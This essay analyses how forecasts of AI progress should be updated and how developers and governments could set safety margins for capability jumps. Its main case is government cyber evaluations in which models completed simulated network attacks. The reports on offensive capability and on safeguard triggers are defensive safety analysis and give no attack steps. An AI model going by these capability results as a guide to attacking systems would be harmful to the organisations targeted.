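Most surprises are probably a mixture. Suppose the true level follows a random walk and each score adds independent noise. Let $q$ be the variance of the lasting shocks divided by the variance of the noise, and let $p$ be the forecaster's uncertainty about the level before seeing a new score, measured as a variance in the same units. The best rule, known as the Kalman filter, moves the estimated level by a fraction $K=p/(1+p)$ of the surprise. This fraction is the gain. Seeing the score reduces the uncertainty to $p/(1+p)$, and the next lasting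 shock adds $q$. After many observations these effects balance:

$$p=\frac{p}{1+p}+q \quad\Rightarrow\quad K=\frac{\sqrt{q^2+4q}-q}{2}.$$

| Lasting shocks relative to noise, $q$ | Gain $K$ | Effect of a 3-point surprise on dates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.6 months earlier |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.5 months earlier |
| 4 | 0.83 | 2.0 months earlier |
| 10 | 0.92 | 2.2 months earlier |

For the ECI, the gain is probably high. Quarterly steps vary by about 1.7 points. If errors of 0.5 to 0.7 points in each score account for part of that variation, $q$ is between about 4 and 10, and a forecaster should treat 80 to 90% of a surprise as lasting. Scores on a benchmark with a few dozen questions are much noisier, so the same rule gives a smaller change.

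A surprise also changes the estimated drift. Suppose the forecaster estimates drift by averaging nine quarterly steps, and the latest step is 3 points larger than expected. If the whole surprise is lasting, the average rises by a third of a point per quarter, from 15 to about 16.3 points a year. For the threshold that was three years away, the higher level brings the date forward by 2.4 months and the higher drift by another 2.7. For a threshold six years away, the higher drift brings the date forward by nearly six months. In general, the change in drift moves the date more than the change in level does when the threshold is further away than the length of the history used to estimate the drift.

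Claude Fable 5.2's record in November, for example, was 2 to 4 points above what a drift of 15 points a year implied for that quarter, allowing for possible re-estimation of the index. With a gain of 0.85, the higher estimated level alone brings dates forward by about one to three months. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the index. A second developer reaching the same level makes a lucky score less likely, although an error in the benchmarks could affect both models.

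A forecaster might also wonder whether the surprise marks a permanent doubling of the drift. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting such accelerations on simulated data. It usually noticed a doubling within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations without any acceleration. Suppose there was a 10% chance of a doubling beforehand and the method never misses one. After an alarm, the probability is

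$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.90\times0.38}\approx 23\%.$$

This is a reason to look for other evidence, such as a developer's internal data, before assuming that future progress will be twice as fast.

### Which forecasts should not drift?

If the drift is known, the forecast arrival date in the random walk is

$$t+\frac{d-X_t}{\mu}.$$

When a quarter brings exactly the expected progress, the forecast date stays the same, because the expected wait has shortened by the three months that passed. Only the shock, the difference between actual and expected progress, changes the date, so the expected date is a martingale even though the capability index is a submartingale.

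As with forecasts of a score, the next revision to a forecast date should average zero, because a forecaster who expects next month's date to be earlier should already have moved today's. The date can still move earlier several times in a row, just as a fair coin can land heads repeatedly, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision.

The rule applies to expected values, but forecasters mostly publish medians. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a milestone arrives in 2028 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2040. The median is 2028. If an experiment next year will reveal which date is right, the median will either stay at 2028 or move 12 years later. On average, it will move 4.8 years later, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. The expected date is 2032.8, and its average movement is zero.

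If there is any chance that a milestone never arrives, its expected date is infinite. The probability that it arrives by a fixed year avoids this problem because it is always finite, and it is also always a martingale under correct updating.

Dates also move later when people look only at cases in which the milestone hasn't happened yet. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. The expected wait is five years. After one year without arrival, the expected date is 5.5 years from the original starting point. There was a 10% chance of arrival in the first year, after an average of half a year, and

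$$0.1\times0.5+0.9\times5.5=5.$$

The possible revisions therefore average to zero, but if a year passes without arrival, the forecast date moves half a year later. The effect is small if arrival within the year was unlikely. With a 10% chance of arrival that year, the median moves only to the old 55th percentile.

A published forecast date can also move because its assumptions changed, even when nothing has happened in AI. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project decided to base its dates on the assumption that development would be as fast as is technically feasible, without government measures to slow it down. Some of its authors had already been assuming this, although its documentation implied otherwise.

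New data should narrow the forecast on average. The expected fall in the variance of $T$ equals the variance of the next revision, so a forecaster who expects large revisions must already have a wide range of possible dates. Some news can still widen the range. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty, the project replied that it should on average, but that signs of slower progress might spread the probability over more years.

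### How forecasters have revised their dates

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists past median forecasts for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table shows some of these dates for Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. The April 2026 dates are based on a shift of about 1.5 years that was reported later.

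| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Both forecasters moved their dates slightly earlier in August 2026 and much earlier in November. Each made 11 revisions over the whole record, which for Kokotajlo goes back to 2018. For each forecaster, eight of the ten revisions after the first went in the same direction as the one before. If the directions were independent coin tosses, at least eight of the ten would match the previous one about 5% of the time.

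This is weak evidence that their revisions were predictable. The two men work together and respond to the same news, so their records aren't independent. The figures are also medians, and some of the small revisions depend on reading a forecast that gives only a year as the middle of that year. A forecaster who announces one change of mind in stages also produces a run of revisions in the same direction. In August 2025, November 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, perhaps partly for this reason.

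Probabilities for a fixed year provide a cleaner test. In 2021, Lifland thought, roughly, that transformative AI had a little more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He put it at about 20% in July 2022. By mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035, so the probability had passed 50%, although AGI and transformative AI are defined somewhat differently. A martingale that starts at 10% has at most a $10/50$, or 20%, chance of ever reaching 50%. If it reached 50% more often, its average would exceed 10%. Lifland's move from 2060 to 2031 is therefore unusual but well within what a careful forecaster might experience.

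He says he revised his dates in 2022 because he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, which is the kind of news that should change a forecast. He says he revised them again in mid-2024 at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with earlier dates. Their arguments may have been good, but he could have considered them sooner.

Some reported changes in forecasts come partly from comparing different statistics. When the group published a new model, several newspapers compared its earlier most likely year for AGI with the new median dates and concluded that it had pushed back its AGI forecast by years. In a distribution with a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median, so part of that apparent delay would exist even if the forecast hadn't changed.

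### The revision of November 2026

The size of recent revisions is easier to judge than their direction. If the drift were known, a typical quarterly shock of 1.7 points would move an arrival date by about six weeks. Re-estimating the drift each quarter might raise that to three months. In April 2026, both forecasters moved their AGI dates by about 18 months in one quarter, so they must have changed their minds about the drift, the threshold or the structure of the model.

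The November change was larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have a fully automated research staff than the best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given this milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Lifland as saying that his own median had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

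The main cause was METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. That implies an AI-driven speedup of $1+0.8\times0.9$, or about 1.7. A speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance in Kokotajlo's August model, and an even lower chance in the other authors' models.

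A doubling of the drift explains part of the change. Halving the time left until Lifland's old median of about 2030 gives a date in the second half of 2028. Reaching 2027 requires something more, such as a lower threshold or further acceleration as AI does more of the research. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods:

| Method | Forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
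| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the research speedup gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolate the speedup that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Full model, given a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives a later date if it must also match an estimated speedup of 1.2 in May 2026. The methods' results agree fairly well, but the methods rely on many of the same observations and assumptions about how progress works. Agreement had already misled the group once, in August, when three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder and the group said it felt somewhat more confident as a result. It also warned then that subconscious bias might have affected its choice of parameters.

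METR's estimate is less certain than the new dates suggest. 凤凰网 reports a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the acceleration, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about test difficulty. The 80% share of the acceleration attributed to AI is an acknowledged guess, and if the true acceleration is 1.1, that share gives a speedup of only 1.08, which would not have been surprising. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence.

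Zvi agrees that dates should move earlier but thinks forecasters should have moved them much of the way months before, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. If he is right, the August forecasts failed to use public information, and an observer could have predicted the direction of the November revision. His criticism is partly fair, but AI companies have reasons to exaggerate, so an outside organisation's examination of internal data was new evidence. Zvi also puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, which implies that the group may now have moved its dates too far.

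### Surveys and prediction platforms

Larger groups have also mostly moved their forecasts earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, estimates for two definitions of AGI had gone from about 50 years away to about five as of 2025.

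Sarma and colleagues argue that agreement between methods strengthens the case for earlier dates. Their argument is reasonable for the overall direction, but the methods are less independent than they seem, since survey respondents and Metaculus users follow the same news about AI. Repeated movement in one direction also suggests that forecasters adjusted too slowly. A user who expected the Metaculus median to keep falling should already have entered an earlier date.

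These medians can also move for reasons unrelated to AI. Different people answer each time, and a group's median isn't the expectation of any one person. Question wording can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, as much as the change between the two surveys, although the surveys avoid some of this by repeating the same questions. The report also notes that few forecasts in the field have resolved, so nobody can measure how accurate long-range AGI dates tend to be.

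### How accurate were earlier extrapolations?

Forecasts of benchmark scores resolve much sooner. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best systems would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. They extended a straight line through the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and used an S-curve to convert those ratings into benchmark scores. In tests on earlier data, the method had missed by about 9.5 points on average, over periods as short as two months.

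The best scores that developers had reported by January 2026 were slightly above 80%, including 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The forecast was therefore about six points too high, or roughly three to four months too early on its own S-curve, which is a good result for a forecast made 11 months ahead. The researchers had warned that reasoning models might make their forecast too low, but it was too high. One possible reason is that their S-curve approaches 100%, while flawed questions can keep the highest achievable score below that. They also predicted 54% for their simple setup, but scores from better-equipped systems can't be used to check that prediction.

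The researchers gave a central date of March 2026 for reaching 90%, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, which is five months earlier to 18 months later. The inverse Gaussian distribution has a long late tail like this, and uncertainty about the drift makes it longer. In the earlier example, raising the drift from 15 points a year to 20 shortens the three-year wait by nine months, while lowering it to 10 lengthens the wait by 18 months.

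The forecast by Ho and colleagues has almost two years left to run. They extended the frontier's growth of 0.55 capability units a year (with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67) to about 4.4 units in October 2028. Comparing 11 models that have scores on both scales gives about 25 ECI points per unit. The forecast is therefore equivalent to growth of about 14 points a year and an ECI of about 195 in October 2028. Here is how it has done so far:

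| Date | Forecast, converted to ECI | Actual frontier |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 156 | 154.7 |
| June 2026 | 163 | 161.3 |
| September 2026 | 167 | 166 |
| November 2026 | 168 | 174 |

The conversion could be off by a couple of points, so the forecast was essentially correct until September. The November record is about six points above the forecast. The frontier would now have to slow to about 11 points a year to end up at 195. Ho and colleagues also found that a straight line fitted in September 2024 would have given slightly too low a prediction for the following year. They deliberately chose a difficult starting date, just before the first reasoning models.

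The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, is a more detailed extrapolation. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that real progress had been 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's speed, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%. By November, the group thought the AI-driven speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The two judgements can both be true because they measure different things. But the group was assessing its own scenario, and it had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025.

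An extrapolation can also predict an index correctly without predicting the ability people care about. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Naam thinks this is because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can score, while real work is messier. A few months of data from one company can't establish a long-term trend, and people may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Still, if the gap he describes persists, benchmark scores could reach a forecast threshold on time while the real-world milestone is still years away.

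## How can developers and governments plan for jumps they cannot time?

A forecast date averages over good and bad surprises, but to choose safeguards for the next AI model, a developer or government needs to know how much that model could improve at one dangerous capability, such as carrying out cyberattacks. A general index can hide such a jump. The ECI frontier made a fairly ordinary gain in the third quarter of 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. But *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run of the institute's hardest simulated attack. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded at it.

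### The UK's cyber tests

AISI estimates how long its cyber tasks take human experts, then calculates the task length, or time horizon, at which models succeed 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

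The 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The size of the latest jump is harder to measure because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, so both models may be far better than these tasks can show.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into a cyber version of the ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). The benchmarks mostly measure how well models exploit known software flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in discovering new flaws.

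AISI also runs longer tests called cyber ranges, in which a model has to complete a whole attack on a simulated network. One has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the range in 3 of its 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished it, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

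The average rose by only six steps while the rate of complete attacks went from zero to 30%. No one could have told from the earlier average how close complete attacks were, because a model that always gets stuck halfway averages 16 steps, and so does one that finishes half of its attempts and fails the rest at the first step.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that models solved it the first time AISI used it, and that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the range had been expected to remain unsolved until the following year, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*.

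Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports success in all 23 completed runs, but also a setup error that gave both models more initial access than AISI intended. The simulation had no human defenders, and the models' usual safeguards were off. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

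Even "cyber capability" may be too broad a category for planning. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI-testing company Irregular, describes a sharp overall increase over GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models scored 52% and 51% on evasion. Defences that rely on detecting attackers may therefore have weakened less than the overall result suggests.

### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, measures something much less dangerous. Models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, which people can do. The scores come from ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, for GPT-5.5, from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from the organisation behind the benchmark for the others, in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra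 on ARC-AGI-3*. The gains are calculated from them:

| Model | Score | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | +6.3 | +1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | +22.4 | +1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | +32.5 | +1.4 |

Every gain was much larger than the one before in percentage points, but the gains were nearly equal in logits. Extending the first three scores in logits would have predicted about 27% for the next record, close to the actual 30.2%. But few people would have trusted a trend based on two scores near zero, where solving one more game level greatly changes the logit. The time between models also varied.

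The test setup matters about as much as the choice of scale. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of setup on GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Tripling the model's 7.8% would give about 23%, a gain of 1.3 logits, as much as a typical step between models in the table. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different setup that preserved its reasoning between requests. A planner who tests a model with a basic setup may therefore see its score jump later even though the model hasn't changed.

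### A safety margin below the threshold

Developers can respond to unpredictable steps by acting before a model reaches a dangerous level. A developer chooses a threshold, subtracts a margin, and introduces safeguards as soon as a model enters the margin. The margin has to be at least as large as the next step, or a model could pass the threshold without first being observed in the margin.

If quarterly ECI steps follow a normal distribution with the average (3.9 points) and standard deviation (1.7) seen since June 2024, one step in twenty will exceed $3.9 + 1.645\times1.7 = 6.7$ points, or about five months of average progress. Cyber capability would have needed a wider margin. If evaluators test a new model every three months and the previous one was exactly on trend, a model 7 months ahead of trend has made 10 months' worth of progress in a single step.

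| Basis for the margin | Months of average progress |
|---|---|
| Average ECI step | 3 |
| ECI step exceeded one time in twenty | 5 |
| Cyber step like GPT-5.5 | 6 (interval 4 to 8) |
| Cyber step like Mythos Preview | 10 (interval 6 to 16) |

A margin sized from the general index would have been about half as large as Mythos Preview required. Planners also have to convert the margin from months back into a capability level, and that level depends on the trend. If the time horizon doubles every 8 months, a 10-month margin starts when the horizon is 42% of the threshold. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the margin starts at 23%.

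A planner who has data on only a few past steps could use the largest one as the margin. If every ordering of the past steps and the next one is equally likely, the next step has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of exceeding the largest of $n$ earlier ones. That chance is 11% with eight past steps, and it takes 19 to reduce it to 5%. The risk also grows with the number of dangerous capabilities. With four that move independently and have eight past steps each, the chance that at least one exceeds its record is $1-(8/9)^4$, or 38%. These risks are higher if progress is speeding up.

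A margin also requires a scale for measuring distance to the threshold, but developers' thresholds can be verbal descriptions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" cyber threshold. One of the two ways a model can meet it is by devising and carrying out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. That description provides no scale on which to subtract a margin of five months.

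OpenAI has been cautious in a different way, by treating a model as possibly dangerous until tests rule it out. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and a few earlier models "High", the level below Critical, and then announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. This approach works like a margin, but its size depends on how uncertain the evaluators are, and evaluators can judge differently. AISI described Zero Energy as a simulated hardened network, and Astra broke into it every time, while Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

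### Testing during training

Developers can also make the steps smaller by testing a model several times before it is finished. If a training run adds 10 months' worth of capability and developers test it at five evenly spaced points, each test should reveal about two months' worth. This assumes abilities develop gradually. If one appears abruptly, as in the small models with different random seeds, frequent testing can still catch it soon afterwards but doesn't make the jump smaller.

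Mythos Preview shows why testing only new releases is risky. AISI later received a newer version of the same model, which completed the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It also completed a second range, which the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. These numbers are small. If each version had ten attempts on the second range and both were equally good, all three successes would still come from the newer version by chance about 10% of the time. But Epoch AI also found a large difference between an early version of Mythos Preview and the one Anthropic gave to its partners, so the improvement was probably real.

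The number of attempts matters as much as the interval between tests. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, chance of failing ten attempts in a row. Evaluators need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Mathur reports that the median cost of a successful run on Zero Energy was $168 for the newer Astra model and $429 for the older one. Even at the higher price, 29 attempts would cost about $12,000, which is trivial for a company training frontier models.

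Building suitable tests is much harder than running them. Five months of work on Zero Energy produced a test that couldn't distinguish between the two Astra models, because both always succeeded. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they roughly double while a team builds such a test. So the team has to aim well above the current frontier, but a test that is too hard gives no warning until a model suddenly passes it. A series of tests of varying difficulty is therefore more useful than one very hard test.

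Evaluators also have to give the model good tools and enough computing time. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and expected further gains beyond it. If a developer tests with less computing time than an attacker could use, the margin has to cover that difference as well.

### Measures agreed in advance

Developers and governments can also decide beforehand what they will do when a particular result appears. Then they don't have to predict the date or start negotiating after a worrying result. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers based on observable events, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research. They also argue that annual assessments would be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. If the cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months,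 it would grow nearly sixfold between annual tests, compared with about 1.6-fold between quarterly ones.

This approach assumes that the measures take effect before the capability causes serious harm. A developer can restrict its own model, but similar models soon become available elsewhere. In June 2026, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) trailed the leading models in cyber capabilities by 4 to 7 months, according to AISI. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

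Suppose a government needs 12 months to secure its old computer systems. If it waits until a frontier model demonstrates a dangerous ability, an equally capable open-weight model could be available 5 to 8 months before the work is finished. The work would have to start at least 5 to 8 months before the frontier reaches the danger level, so its trigger would need to be set some margin below that level. A trigger at the danger level itself is suitable only for faster measures, such as limiting who can use a new model.

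Some precautions are worth taking without waiting for a particular test result, because they benefit organisations even if AI progress slows down. After the Zero Energy result, Infosecurity Magazine quoted Haigh's advice to disconnect systems that don't need internet access, maintain tested backups and fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. He acknowledged that none of this was new.

### How long does it take to confirm a faster pace?

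A trigger can depend on one result or on a change in the trend. A trend trigger is slower, because it takes several results to distinguish a faster pace from a few lucky gains.

Suppose the ECI's drift doubles from 3.9 to 7.8 points per quarter, while the standard deviation stays at 1.7. An observer raises an alarm if the average gain since the change is more than two standard errors above 3.9. Each check has about a 2% chance of a false alarm.

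| Quarters since the change | Average gain needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm | Progress since the change, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 62% | 6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 89% | 12 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 98% | 18 |

It takes about two quarters to establish the doubling with reasonable confidence, and by then capabilities have advanced as much as they would have in a year at the old pace. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the observer knows the old drift exactly and starts counting at the right moment. If the observer has to estimate the old drift from eight earlier steps, the chance of detection after two quarters falls to about 82%.

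Smaller accelerations take far longer to detect because the number of quarters required grows with the inverse square of the change. A 50% increase in drift takes eight quarters to detect with the same confidence. In those two years, AI would make as much progress as it would have made in three years at the old pace.

In their simulations, Ho and colleagues detected a doubling in half that time or less, but with far more false alarms. The false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54% across noise levels and observation periods, and detection took about four times as long when the data were eight times as noisy. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did, so an acceleration may take longer to detect if one company moves ahead of the others.

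A developer's policy might require stronger safeguards after a sustained twofold acceleration. Ho and colleagues found a 1.95-fold acceleration in the real data, just short of their twofold threshold for detection. METR's interval for Anthropic's recent acceleration included values above and below two, so even a study with access to internal data couldn't establish whether the company had crossed such a threshold. Requiring the acceleration to be sustained adds further delay, because the developer has to wait to see whether it lasts.

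Without that requirement, a temporary jump can set off the trigger. In the last two quarters of 2024, the ECI rose by an average of 6.35 points per quarter, just enough to trigger an alarm under the two-quarter rule, but its growth then slowed for three quarters. The opposite problem occurred with AISI's cyber tests. The faster trend that AISI reported in February 2026 had begun in late 2024, more than a year earlier.

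For these reasons, urgent safeguards should depend on what a model can do rather than on a trend. One well-run test may be enough to establish that a model has a capability. Trends are more useful for adjusting margins and deciding how often to test, where a few months' delay does less damage.

### Are wide margins worth the cost?

Developers who keep a wide margin will usually act too early. If they keep a 10-month margin to guard against a jump like Mythos Preview but progress continues at its ordinary pace, the safeguards will be in place about 10 months before a model reaches the threshold. When the safeguard is a pause in training or a delayed release, a company can lose much of its lead, which may benefit less careful competitors, and users go without a better model.

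Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of the safeguard and the harm it would prevent. If the safeguard costs $C$, and being unprepared when a model crosses the threshold would cause harm $H$, acting early pays when

$$p > \frac{C}{H},$$

where $p$ is the chance that the next model crosses the threshold. This assumes that the safeguard would prevent all of the harm. With a 10% chance, an early safeguard is worthwhile if the harm is more than ten times its cost. Extra testing and better security against theft of the model easily meet that condition for a serious cyber threat. A long pause may not. A developer can therefore introduce cheap safeguards far below the threshold and keep expensive ones for models close to it, instead of using one margin for everything.

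Besides triggering unneeded safeguards, false alarms may also lead people to ignore later warnings. At the 2% rate in the calculation, someone who checks each quarter's gain separately for five years has about a 37% chance of at least one false alarm. The first response to an alarm should therefore be inexpensive and reversible, such as another round of tests on the model that caused it. That would have been sensible in late 2024, when the jump was real but the faster pace didn't last.

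Developers may argue for narrower margins than those based on past public scores, because their small-scale experiments can predict some benchmark scores well. A step that surprises outsiders may not surprise the company. This is a good argument where a developer has a record of accurate predictions. But those predictions work best on tasks where small models already show some progress, and dangerous capabilities often require a long series of steps that small models can't complete.

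Recent events also suggest that developers' foresight is limited. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said it had concluded only the night before its announcement, from test results and expert assessments, that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. A company may have expected such a result without saying so, but outsiders have no way to check. To make this possible, developers could give an outside evaluator a prediction and a range for each dangerous capability before a training run. After enough runs, the size of their errors would show how much margin they need. Until then, evaluators would rely on the size of past jumps.
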